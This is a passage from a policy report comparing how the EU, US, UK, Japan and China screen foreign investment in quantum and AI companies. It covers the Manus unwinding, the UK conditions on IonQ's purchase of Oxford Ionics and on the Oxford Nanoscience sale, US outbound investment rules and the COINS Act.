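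EU member states must screen investments in companies that develop, produce or sell anything on the EU's lists of dual-use and military goods, and in companies that research, develop or produce quantum or semiconductor technology. For AI, the duty covers research and development. Member states must also screen investments in critical infrastructure, strategic raw materials, parts of the financial system and election infrastructure, and they may add other sectors.

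Approval is required in advance because an investor may see designs or data as soon as it gains influence, and officials cannot undo that disclosure. Each national authority has 45 days for a first review and may then open an in-depth investigation, for which the law sets no common time limit. If an investor fails to seek required approval, authorities must be able to review the deal for at least two years after completion.

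The law sets no percentage. It covers investments that create "lasting and direct links" and allow "effective participation in the management or control" of the company. An investor could meet this test through votes, board seats or even its leverage as an important supplier. A purely financial holding is not covered. Orsino's 15% stake with a board seat would probably qualify. It is much less clear whether a 6% stake would qualify if it came with the right to inspect Larkfield's circuit designs but no say in the business. Unlike the American test, the European one depends on influence, not access to information, so an investor who wanted only to learn might escape review in Europe unless national law goes further.

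The new law also covers purchases through EU subsidiaries. Suppose Orsino's Luxembourg subsidiary buys a Finnish maker of quantum chips. The 2019 law does not cover the purchase because the buyer is legally European. From 2028, Finland will have to treat the purchase as Orsino's. But the common rules exempt new facilities, so Orsino could build its own laboratory in Finland and recruit the chipmaker's engineers without advance approval, unless Finland chooses to require it.

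#### The definitions in Annex I

Annex I covers "any technology or know-how related to" quantum computing, quantum communications or quantum sensing. It sets no threshold for the number of qubits or the error rate and makes no exception for basic research, so it covers a university spin-off that has an idea for a quantum sensor but no product. The annex's semiconductor entry also names quantum chips and cryogenic components, which work at very low temperatures, so many suppliers are covered too.

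The AI entry begins almost as broadly, with "any technology or know-how specifically related to a machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions. It then limits this to technology used for either of two purposes:

- "general-purpose AI models", or systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application";
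- "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systems based on them.

A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks, such as a large language model. The EU's AI Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, a level that the leading models exceed. The EU's screening rules clearly cover the developers of those models. Read literally, they also cover a ten-person start-up that builds a tax adviser on one of them, since its product is a system based on such a model. It is also unclear whether the words about space and defence limit the models themselves or only the systems built on them. National authorities will have to settle both questions in guidance. The British government, by contrast, is trying to exclude companies that use standard AI tools.

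#### How authorities should decide

Under the EU Screening Regulation, officials reviewing a deal consider both the company and the investor. For the company, they look at the protection of intellectual property, the supply of critical inputs, access to sensitive information, and the availability of critical technologies, including whether the deal would move them out of the EU. For the investor, they ask whether it is likely to pursue a foreign government's policy or help build up a foreign army, whether it has broken conditions on an earlier deal, and whether its owners can be identified.

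EU screening rules must not discriminate between non-EU countries, so they have no equivalent of the American category of excepted investors. An American fund and a Chinese fund go through the same procedure but are unlikely to get the same decision, because officials must consider whether an investor's home law obliges it to share information for intelligence purposes without due process or oversight. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work, so this factor will usually count against Chinese investors even though the EU rules name no country.

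If officials find a likely threat to security or public order, they can impose conditions. These might change the investor's voting rights, restrict its access to technology, guarantee supplies to a particular customer or keep certain data in the EU. A state may prohibit or unwind the deal only if no other measure would adequately address the threat. The parties can challenge the decision in court.

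#### Why each country still decides for itself

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the new law does not change this. The country where the company is established makes the decision, even if the Commission and the other 26 governments object. It must tell them about the most sensitive cases, including any purchase in the listed sectors by an investor that a foreign government controls. Other states can comment, and the Commission can issue an opinion. The deciding country must give these views "due consideration", hold a meeting if asked, and, if it disagrees, explain why within seven days of the decision taking effect.

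That is weaker than a veto, but it may help with a problem particular to the quantum industry, where one machine uses parts from several countries. The purchase of a Dutch chipmaker could threaten a German computer company that has no other supplier. Germany would have a right to be heard, but the Netherlands would decide. The Commission can also issue an opinion on several deals together, for instance if one investor were buying small suppliers in five countries and no single purchase looked alarming.

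National rules will still matter under the new EU law, which lets each country set its own voting thresholds. Germany currently requires an investor from outside the EU to file before acquiring 20% or more of the votes in a company that develops or makes quantum technology. A 15% stake in a quantum firm could need approval in one member state but not in its neighbour, as long as both respect the common test of influence. Germany will have to change other rules. It now requires filings for selected entries on the dual-use list and must extend this to the whole list, which the law firm Gleiss Lutz calls a significant tightening. The EU added quantum computers and some of their cooling equipment to that list in 2025.

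### Japan and the indirect investor

Japan sets a much lower threshold. Under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, a foreign investor must file before buying 1% of a listed company in a designated sector, or a single share of an unlisted one. The designated sectors include the manufacture of many dual-use goods, and Japan, like the United States, controls exports of advanced quantum computers.

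Such a low threshold would overwhelm officials if it applied to every pension fund, so investors can often skip the filing if they agree to stay passive. This means not taking a board seat, proposing the sale of a sensitive business or seeking unpublished technical information. The rights they give up are close to those that bring a minority stake under CFIUS. The exemption does not cover unlisted companies in the most sensitive sectors, so a foreign fund would probably have to file for even a tiny stake in a private maker of controlled quantum computers.

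Japan does not waive the duty to file for investors from friendly countries. The government can order an investor to change or cancel a deal. In 2008 it stopped TCI, a British fund, from raising its stake in the electricity company J-Power to 20%.

However, the Act covered people who bought shares in Japanese companies but not those who bought the foreign owner of such shares. For example, if a French company owns 30% of a Japanese maker of quantum sensors and a fund from a rival state buys the French company, the fund gains whatever influence the 30% brings without buying anything in Japan. A law of May 2026 extends review to such indirect investors. The EU's rule on subsidiaries addresses a similar problem, since in both cases the share register does not show who has the influence. Enforcement may be difficult when buyer and seller are both abroad and the Japanese stake is a small part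 of the deal.

### China's ownership limits and security review

China restricts foreign ownership in some industries regardless of a deal's security risk. It publishes these limits in a "negative list", whose 2024 edition has 29 entries, none of them for quantum technology or AI as such. But foreigners may generally own no more than half of a company that provides value-added telecoms services, a licence category that covers many online businesses, and they may not invest in online news or publishing. A foreign buyer might therefore be unable to buy a majority stake in a company that offers an AI service to the Chinese public, but the list would not prevent it from buying a maker of quantum sensors.

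Security review is separate and can apply to either purchase. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, houses the review office and leads the system jointly with the Ministry of Commerce. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that investors must file before any investment in a military-related business. In other important sectors, including information technology, internet services and "key technologies", they must file if they would gain control.

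An investor with less than half the shares still has control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A preliminary review takes 15 working days, a general review 30 and a special review 60. Officials can extend the special review in special circumstances. They may clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and they can order the parties to reverse a completed deal.

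#### The Manus case

Manus, an AI start-up founded in Wuhan and Beijing, became well known in March 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it for about $2 billion. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the purchase closed that month and Meta began to integrate the business, although Zhou describes the deal as only proposed.

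On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told all parties to withdraw from it. The order gave no reasons. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that it was one sentence long and did not name Meta. O'Melveny identifies the acquisition as the first completed deal that China had ordered the parties to unwind under its 2021 security-review rules.

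Chinese officials had also considered using export controls and the rules on sending data abroad, but O'Melveny's lawyers point out that neither would have let them reverse a change of ownership. A competition case would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published decision. Security review let officials undo the deal without having to give reasons.

Zhou infers that the government feared losing AI technology, data and engineers to an American rival, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese rules. This is plausible, but the government has not published its reasons, so it remains a lawyer's interpretation. It is clearer that a company that began in China may remain subject to Chinese review even after moving its headquarters, staff and business elsewhere. A foreign investor in such a company can no longer assume it will be free to sell to an American buyer.

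On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent of Meta again and delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, according to Reuters' *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirmed that Manus was operating independently under its original founders by early September.

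The new ownership is less certain. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), a Chinese news article, relayed a Nikkei Asia report that the internet company Tencent would become Manus's largest shareholder. Tencent and two earlier backers, HongShan and ZhenFund, would buy Meta's shares for roughly the price Meta had paid. Tencent had not commented.

If those terms are right, Meta recovered its money but missed out on the increase in Manus's value. The same Chinese report put Manus's annual recurring revenue at $400–500 million by June, up from $100 million at the time of the purchase, though some of the growth came from Meta's advertising system. China may not have recovered everything it wanted to protect, because Meta owned Manus for more than seven months and returning the shares cannot undo what Meta's engineers learned in that time.

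### The five systems compared

The table gives the EU rules that will apply from January 2028. "Allies" means investors from friendly countries.

| System | Main trigger | Quantum coverage | Treatment of allies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign control of any business, or a smaller stake in a sensitive one with board, information or decision rights | Mainly makers of export-controlled hardware | Qualifying investors from four countries are exempt for minority stakes | Conditions; the president can block a deal or order a sale |
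| United Kingdom | More than 25% in 17 sectors; call-in for smaller stakes with influence and for assets | Developers and producers, but not pure researchers, users or component suppliers | No exemption; British buyers must notify too | Conditions, a block or unwinding; unapproved notifiable deals are void |
| EU | Effective participation in management or control, including through an EU subsidiary | All computing, communications and sensing, including research | No exemption by country | Member state imposes conditions, or blocks as a last resort |
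| Japan | 1% of a listed company or any share of an unlisted one in designated sectors; indirect investors under the 2026 law | Mainly through dual-use goods | No exemption by country, but many passive investors need not file | Order to change or cancel the deal |
| China | Any stake in military-related business; control in other important sectors | Not named, but "key technologies" could include it | No published exemption | Conditions, prohibition or unwinding |

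## The case for shutting out investors tied to rival states

Beijing stopped Meta from buying Manus, and many officials in Washington want to keep Chinese investors out of American technology firms, apparently for much the same reason. President Trump set out their case in the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (February 2025). He wrote that China and other adversaries "systematically direct and facilitate investment in United States companies" to obtain technology and gain leverage over strategic industries, often through partner companies or funds in third countries.

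The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) argues that some governments direct companies to obtain technology and compel them to share it with the armed forces. If so, even a Chinese investor with no intention of spying may have to pass on whatever it knows. Officials cannot tell in advance which investors will receive such an order, and nobody can take back a design once an investor has seen it. Supporters of exclusion would therefore rather have a company lose a harmless source of money than risk the country's technological lead by accepting a harmful one.

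The bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has campaigned against American investment in China. In February 2024 it reported that five American venture capital firms had invested more than $3 billion in Chinese technology companies, including some that supplied China's army or surveillance state. Allied security services have mostly advised founders. In October 2023 the services of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly issued security advice to technology start-ups, which included checking who is behind an investor.

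### Four ways an investor could do harm

Officials fear that a hostile investor could learn technical secrets, steer a company's decisions, cut off supplies or watch government customers. The investor would need something different to do each of these.

An investor can learn a company's secrets while owning very little of it. If Orsino had an observer at Larkfield's board meetings, it might find out which circuit designs had failed, which customers were unhappy and when the next product was due. A competitor could use this to avoid some expensive mistakes. But an observer would not normally see complete designs or the weights of an AI model. To see those, Orsino would need inspection rights, a place for its own engineers in the laboratory or access to the company's network. It could negotiate for any of these even if it owned only 5% of the shares.

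An investor can steer a company's decisions if it has enough votes or a veto, or if the company badly needs money. With one seat on a board of five, Orsino could argue against a defence contract but not prevent it. It would have more power if Larkfield needed its consent to issue new shares, or if no other investor were willing to lead the next funding round. Orsino could then press Larkfield to open its next laboratory abroad or license its designs to an affiliate. Many quantum start-ups depend on repeated funding rounds, so an investor can gain such leverage with far less than half the votes.

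An investor usually needs full control to cut off supply, since managers would otherwise have no reason to turn away paying customers. A majority owner could stop deliveries to particular countries, move production or close the factory. The damage would depend on how quickly customers could find another supplier. A minority investor might restrict supply by contract, for instance by buying exclusive rights to several years of output as part of the deal.

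An investor needs access to records to watch a company's government customers. Orsino might learn from a list of large orders in the board papers that a navy had bought quantum sensors and roughly when it would install them. Orsino would need further records, such as maintenance reports, to learn how the navy used them. If customers rent a quantum computer through the cloud, the operator's logs may show who ran which jobs. An AI company that hosts its own model may hold its customers' questions and documents.

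The size of a stake is a poor guide to the danger it poses, and CFIUS's rules on minority stakes reflect this. The investor's origin matters more for some harms than for others. A fund from a friendly country is less likely than a Chinese fund to pass designs to a hostile army, but it could close a factory just as easily.

### Why small early stakes matter

The best-known argument for worrying about small stakes came from the Pentagon's innovation unit, which helps the armed forces adopt commercial technology. At the time, officials lacked an overall picture of Chinese investment in American technology and of which technologies they should protect, according to *Exploring China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a project page by the Presidential Innovation Fellows on a government website. In *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, Brown and Singh (2018) tried to provide that picture by counting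 venture capital deals. They found that Chinese investors took part in 10–16% of all American venture deals between 2015 and 2017, a record level.

The 10–16% figure counts any deal in which a Chinese investor took part, even if American funds put in most of the capital, so it is not the Chinese share of the money invested. Acquisition Talk's *Tech competition in China and the United States with Michael Brown* (2020), the introduction to an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, puts Chinese participation at $300 million in 2010 and $11.52 billion in 2015. Those sums probably include what other investors put into the same funding rounds. The rise was steep, but the figures are a much better measure of how many companies Chinese investors had some connection with than of how much those investors spent or learned.

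For a government that wants to acquire technology, buying a stake in a new company is cheaper than a later takeover and attracts less attention. The investor can see what the founders are trying before they have a product, and often before any official has considered controlling the technology. It may keep its right to information as the company grows. By taking small stakes in several competitors, it could also compare their approaches, which no single founder can do. Before the 2018 reform of CFIUS, an investor could do all this without seeking approval.

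MacroPolo (2018), a publication on China's economy and technology, wrote that the study played a major role in the tensions of the time, though a less prominent one than the government's main trade report on China. Acquisition Talk credits the study with launching FIRRMA, the 2018 reform.

The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that Chinese direct investment of all kinds in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018. FIRRMA cannot explain most of this drop, because its main rules took effect only in 2020, and Beijing had begun to restrict money leaving the country. The total consists mainly of takeovers and new facilities, so it is a poor measure of venture stakes. Few CFIUS filings on critical-technology firms now involve Chinese investors.

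Some of the money may have come through American funds instead. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2022), a Washington think tank, drew attention to Chinese investors that become limited partners in these funds, meaning they supply money but do not manage it. FDD pointed to China Investment Corporation, the country's largest sovereign wealth fund, and argued that such stakes bring access to technology and "tremendous influence".

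A limited partner could plausibly influence a fund, since a manager who hopes it will invest again has a reason to be helpful. The claim that limited partners gain access to technology needs more evidence, because one that receives a start-up's technical secrets loses its exemption from CFIUS review. Without those secrets, a limited partner can still learn which start-ups the fund considers promising, which is useful but much less valuable than a chip design.

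### The America First Investment Policy

The White House's policy of 21 February 2025 makes an investor's ties to China the main test. Restrictions on investors' access to businesses with critical technology, infrastructure or personal data "will ease in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from the acquisition practices of China and other adversaries. The policy also lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the government of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela as adversaries.

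The policy works on a sliding scale, which also applies to investors from friendly countries. Suppose three funds want to invest in an American maker of quantum chips. A Chinese state fund has no distance from Beijing, while a Canadian pension fund with no Chinese partners has a great deal. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund that runs a data-centre business with a Chinese company falls between them, and could improve its position by ending the partnership. The policy therefore gives third-country investors a reason to choose between American and Chinese partners. The president also promised a fast track for allied investors who avoid working with adversaries. But he did not define how officials should measure distance, so the Gulf fund cannot be sure how much it would gain by giving up its partner.

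Even investors from China may buy passive stakes. The White House says that it will "welcome and encourage passive investments from all foreign persons", meaning stakes that carry no control, voting rights, board rights, influence over management or access to unpublished technical information. Crowell's *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy* (2025) notes that CFIUS rules already largely exempted such stakes. The official American position is thus milder than FDD's, since it assumes that passive investment does little harm.

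The policy is harsher than it first appears for investors who want more than a passive stake. The president told officials to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries, and generally to limit conditions to actions that a company can complete within a set time. A company can sell a sensitive subsidiary by a deadline, but keeping a Chinese director away from circuit designs requires checks for as long as the director serves. Officials who follow the instruction strictly will more often have to choose between blocking a Chinese stake and stripping it of all access.

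The White House also plans to seek stronger CFIUS powers over greenfield investments, in which a foreign company builds a new operation instead of buying an existing one, and to restrict adversaries' access to American talent in sensitive fields, especially AI. These plans address a gap that the EU's common rules also leave open. But a presidential memorandum cannot expand CFIUS's legal powers, and the president promised to consult Congress about the change.

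### The same argument in reverse

Outbound screening applies this reasoning to American investors abroad. When an American fund backs a Chinese company, it may also bring advice, contacts, customers and a reputation that attracts other investors. Treasury officials call these "intangible benefits" and argue they can make an investment worth more than the capital alone. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of FDD as saying that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

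Passive investment helps the company that receives it, and a passive Chinese investor in an American company learns nothing secret. This explains why the White House could welcome such investment while also considering limits on what American pension funds, university endowments and buyers of listed shares may put into Chinese technology.

The outbound rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and applies to companies elsewhere if Chinese investors own at least half of them. The table follows the legal text of the *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

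| Field | Americans may not invest if the company | Americans may invest but must notify the Treasury if the company |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | develops any quantum computer, or produces critical components such as dilution refrigerators | No such category |
| Quantum sensing | develops or produces sensors for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | No such category |
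| Quantum communication | develops or produces networks for scaling up quantum computers, for secure communication, or for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | No such category |
| AI, by purpose | develops a system that it designs only for, or intends for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | designs a system for such uses among others, or intends it for cyber security, digital forensics or controlling robots |
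| AI, by training | uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a system, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | uses more than 10²³ operations |

The rule also bans investment in companies that design or make chips meant to run at or below 4.5 kelvin. These may include some quantum processors and their electronics. Investments that would otherwise need only a notification become illegal if the Chinese company is on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

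The ban on American investment in Chinese quantum computing applies regardless of a machine's qubit count or error rate. American export controls start at 34 qubits, but an American may not fund a Chinese start-up that is building a machine with five. The Treasury says the rule is meant to stop a rival from developing technology in the first place, so it may cover work less advanced than anything on the export-control list. One commenter asked the Treasury to exempt medical and geological applications. Officials refused because, they said, even incremental improvements in quality and speed would probably bring China closer to a computer that could break codes.

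Unlike CFIUS, which reviews inbound deals individually, the Treasury leaves outbound investors to determine for themselves whether a deal is legal. They must report notifiable deals within 30 days after completing them. The rule generally excludes listed shares and some limited-partner stakes, and the Treasury can exempt a banned deal in the national interest. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, all concerning semiconductors and AI, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

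The first penalty under the Treasury's outbound investment program shows that even a small deal can lead to a fine. In April 2025 a Chinese fund belonging to Amidi, an American company, invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai firm that develops AI for robots. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a report of the Treasury's announcement, the Treasury fined Amidi for not reporting the investment. The fine was more than twice the sum invested. The Treasury imposed it in July 2026 and announced it in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

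### What the COINS Act adds

The outbound rule originally depended on an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. Congress gave it a statutory basis on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* credits the House Select Committee with initiating the legislation.

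The act extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Maduro, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains. It adds hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, and makes high-performance computing a separate category. The Treasury may add more technologies. According to Latham & Watkins, the Treasury must also let investors ask confidentially whether a deal is legal, and the president may impose sanctions on Chinese defence and surveillance companies. Covington (2025) called the expansion modest.

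The Treasury's plans for carrying out the act are much more ambitious. It proposed the new rules on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. The law requires a final version by 13 March 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rules would "prevent our adversaries from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). Officials also used their power to add biotechnology.

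The draft's largest change for AI is a ban on investing in companies that develop any AI system, whatever its purpose or the computing power used to train it. The draft calls these "super intelligence systems", following an executive order of September 2026 that renamed AI. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury dropped the training thresholds because AI is advancing too quickly for one number to identify the important models. The definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots and drones. The draft would bar an American fund from investing in a Chinese maker of warehouse robots, which it can do today if it notifies the Treasury. There is less room to tighten the rules on quantum investment because the current rule already prohibits nearly all the quantum deals it covers, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound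 Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

Treasury officials also want to reach companies that have left China on paper. The draft covers businesses under Chinese "control or direction", including by contract, and takes into account where a company mainly operates, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury had Manus in mind. The start-up's move to Singapore had made it hard for the Treasury to justify reviewing an investment in it by Benchmark, an American venture firm. Washington now takes much the same view of such companies as Beijing does.

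According to Wiseman and Tang, the new rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The proposal therefore does not include the White House's idea of restricting listed shares.

### Is an investor's origin a good guide to risk?

Critics usually object that nationality is a crude proxy for security risk. Most Chinese investors presumably want to make money, and a government that turns them all away loses capital without gaining any security. A rival state can also work through people of other nationalities, for example by putting money into a fund in a third country or recruiting an employee of an American investor. Officials who look mainly at the buyer's nationality may therefore inspect the wrong deals.

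Supporters reply that the American test is based on an investor's ties to a government, which can be strong or weak whatever the investor's nationality. They add that officials seldom have good evidence of an investor's intentions. Where a state can compel its companies to cooperate, an investor's origin indicates a risk that a clean record cannot rule out, because even an honest investor may later have to obey.

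That reply is a convincing reason to examine Chinese investments more closely, but it does not justify blocking them all. In 2025–26 British officials called in far more deals with Chinese links than they made final orders against. The comparison is rough, because some of the other deals may have been unfinished or abandoned, but officials who looked at the details often seem to have found that they could let a deal go ahead. The investor's access and influence mattered as well as its country of origin, and a stake with neither gives even a hostile government little to exploit.

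A more precise test is also harder to apply. Checking an investor's nationality is easy, but measuring a private fund's "distance" from Beijing means tracing its backers, its partners and the pressure they might face. If officials cannot do this reliably, they may treat every complicated fund as suspicious or fall back on nationality.

### Was there much American money to stop?

Critics of outbound screening add that it can do little about Chinese quantum technology because Americans were investing little in it. RAND researchers reported in 2022 that most Chinese quantum research took place in state-funded laboratories and that the country's start-ups had raised little private capital. The Treasury's 100 notifications included no quantum deals, but that doesn't show that American investment was low. The rule has no notify-only category for quantum technology, so an investor who obeyed it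 would have had nothing to report.

The Treasury responds that the amount of money matters less than what comes with it. A small investment from a famous American fund could help a Chinese start-up hire good people and raise far more at home. An early ban also prevents Americans from building up holdings they would later have to sell.

This answer works better for AI than for quantum technology. The House committee documented billions of dollars of American investment in Chinese technology companies, including AI developers, and private AI start-ups can clearly use foreign contacts and customers. A state laboratory, by contrast, does not need an American fund to introduce it to investors. The quantum ban probably costs Americans little, but there is no good evidence that it has slowed China down. Under the ban, the Treasury also receives no notifications showing which Chinese quantum firms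 American investors would have backed.

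## The case for keeping quantum capability at home whoever the buyer is

A foreign takeover can worry a government even when the buyer comes from an allied country. In 2025, Britain put conditions on two American takeovers of British quantum companies, though the minister did not accuse either buyer of working for a hostile government. He wanted certain machines, and the people who design and build them, to stay in the country.

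Suppose Larkfield is British and a respected American company buys all of it. The new owner may decide it has one laboratory too many and close the British one, or offer the best engineers more money to move to California. When control electronics are scarce, it may serve its American customers first, and American law lets the US government require American suppliers to fill its defence orders before others. None of this requires anyone to wish Britain harm, and a manager trying to cut costs could do most of it.

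American export controls are a less obvious risk. They apply to listed technology inside the United States and continue to apply after it leaves. If Larkfield's engineers send a circuit design to the parent company and colleagues there improve it, the British team may need an American licence, or an exception that Washington could later withdraw, to get the new version back. Before the sale, the team could have made the same improvements in Britain without American permission.

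In Morgan Lewis' *UK Set to Review Acquisition of Quantum Startup on National Security Grounds* (2025), Leonidas Theodosiou, a partner at a law firm, predicted how British officials would review an offer for Oxford Ionics from IonQ, an American maker of quantum computers. He expected them to ask whether Oxford Ionics' intellectual property could move to the United States or fall under American export controls, and whether the sale might weaken Britain's ability to "own, operate and protect" the technology at home.

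People who hold this position want the government to attach conditions to foreign purchases or to own part of the company. They seldom want to ban these purchases, since they usually accept that quantum firms need the money.

### Oxford Ionics

Oxford Ionics, a British company, makes trapped-ion quantum computers, which hold individual charged atoms just above the surface of a chip and use them as qubits. Hogan Lovells (2025), the law firm that advised Oxford Ionics on its sale, wrote that the company held the world records for fidelity, the accuracy of quantum operations. In June 2025 IonQ, an American company that uses the same kind of qubit, agreed to buy it for $1.075 billion, all but about $10 million of it in IonQ shares. Oxford Ionics's owners were therefore exchanging their company mostly for a small stake in IonQ.

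The minister allowed the purchase on 11 September 2025, subject to two conditions. Under the first, IonQ and Oxford Ionics must host current and future generations of Oxford Ionics' hardware in the UK, so that it can be independently tested on request as part of government programmes or contracts. Testing on site lets assessors examine the machine itself, not just the results that a cloud customer would see. Without the reference to future generations, IonQ could meet the condition by leaving one ageing computer in Oxford.

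The second condition requires the companies to maintain Oxford Ionics' science, engineering and infrastructure functions in the UK, including suitably qualified staff, physical and intangible assets, and manufacturing capacity related to developing the hardware. *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025), the UK government's official notice of the order, states only one risk, which relates to "Oxford Ionics' leading role in developing cutting edge quantum computing capabilities". It doesn't mention IonQ's owners or intentions. The government was apparently worried about losing a leading company, whereas in the Versarien case it was worried about who might get the know-how.

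IonQ (2025) announced the clearance the next day and completed the purchase within a week. Harme (2025) reported in *IonQ makes Oxford global R&D hub after USD $1B deal* that the company then made Oxford its global centre for research and development and its headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. IonQ had earlier announced through Business Wire that it expected both founders, Chris Ballance and Tom Harty, to stay and continue their work in the UK.

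IonQ's job advertisements give some idea of what has happened since. In autumn 2026 the company wanted someone to lead about twenty software engineers in Oxford and expected the team to grow, according to its *Director, Systems Software* advertisement. Its *Senior Mechanical Engineer* advertisement describes a group that designs and builds complete systems in house, with its own manufacturing team. A third was for an engineer to lay out new ion-trap chips. In late November IonQ was still trying to hire an assembly engineer in Oxford.

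So IonQ was still designing and building hardware in Oxford more than a year after the order. The advertisements don't show how many people have left, or whether the most important decisions are now made at IonQ's headquarters in Maryland. It is also hard to credit the order with keeping the site open. IonQ had just paid about a billion dollars for a company whose main asset was its team and their designs, and would have had good reason to keep them together without the order. The conditions will matter more if IonQ runs short of money or wants to combine its laboratories.

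### Oxford Nanoscience

The second British case involved a supplier, the refrigerator maker Oxford Nanoscience. It was the original business of Oxford Instruments, which began in 1959 as Oxford University's first technology spin-out. On 10 June 2025, a day after the Oxford Ionics announcement, Oxford Instruments agreed to sell the business to Quantum Design, an American maker of scientific instruments, for up to £60 million in cash (Oxford Instruments, 2025).

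Oxford Instruments, the British owner of Nanoscience, no longer wanted the business. Nanoscience had sales of about £59 million in its latest financial year but an adjusted operating profit of only about £1 million, and Oxford Instruments preferred to concentrate on more profitable work. It planned to return up to £50 million to shareholders. If the government had blocked the sale, the refrigerator business would have stayed with a British parent that had little interest in investing in it.

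The minister instead approved the sale with conditions on 15 December 2025. The companies must maintain Nanoscience's ability to develop and produce dilution refrigerators in the UK "to meet demand from UK Government projects and programmes". They must also continue to supply and service refrigerators for current and future government projects, subject to funding on reasonable commercial terms. The order binds both the American parent and its British subsidiary. According to the UK government's *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited* (2025), the risk was that the UK could lose access to refrigerators for quantum technologies with national security applications.

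These conditions are narrower than those on Oxford Ionics. They do not guarantee refrigerators for a private British company or for a university outside a government programme. How much capability Quantum Design must keep also depends on how much the government orders. If officials buy two refrigerators a year, a small workshop might be enough. The conditions would then preserve some British production, but not a business able to compete with Finland's Bluefors.

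The deal took longer than the buyer and seller had hoped, though it is unclear by how much. Quantum Computing Report (2025) expected it to close by the end of September, and CMS calculates that the clearance came almost three months after that date. But Oxford Instruments had told its shareholders to expect completion between October and December, the third quarter of its financial year, so it seems to have allowed for a fairly long review. Even so, more than six months passed between the agreement and the order, and a company waiting that long for its sale to be approved may find it hard to hire people or plan new products.

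Quantum Design has since completed the purchase. The business is now called Quantum Design Oxford and is based in Abingdon, near Oxford, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Quantum Design Acquires Oxford NanoScience Joining Two Leading Cryogenic Companies*. One of its refrigerators is going to a New York data centre that belongs to the British company Oxford Quantum Circuits. British capability thus depends partly on orders from abroad, which help pay for engineers at home.

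### Public ownership as an anchor

A government can also try to keep a company at home by buying part of it. A majority of the votes lets it block a sale. It can get much the same protection from a "golden share", which carries a veto over particular decisions, such as moving the headquarters. The United States took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. An ordinary small stake carries no such veto, but the money may save the company from having to look for a foreign buyer.

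The American government's new stakes in quantum companies are small and ordinary. In May 2026 it announced a plan to put about $2 billion into nine quantum companies under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds the semiconductor industry. Half was for IBM, according to PC Gamer's *The US government is pumping $2,000,000,000 in CHIPS and Science Act money*. On 8 September the Department of Commerce completed awards of up to $100 million each to D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum, and TechSpot reported that the department would take a minority stake in all three. The department also completed an award of the same size to PsiQuantum that day.

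The money pays for specific engineering work. D-Wave plans a quantum annealer with 100,000 qubits and a more conventional, gate-based machine with 10,000, according to The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Finalizes $100M U.S. Government Agreement for Quantum Computing R&D*. Rigetti will shrink the electronics that read its qubits, develop ways to make better-connected chips, and work on a new cooling system with far greater capacity (Rigetti, 2026). Quantinuum's aims include better optical components and chips for use at very low temperatures, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Quantinuum* (2026). Some of its parts will be made by GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker with a separate $375 million agreement to expand quantum manufacturing.

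#### What the government received

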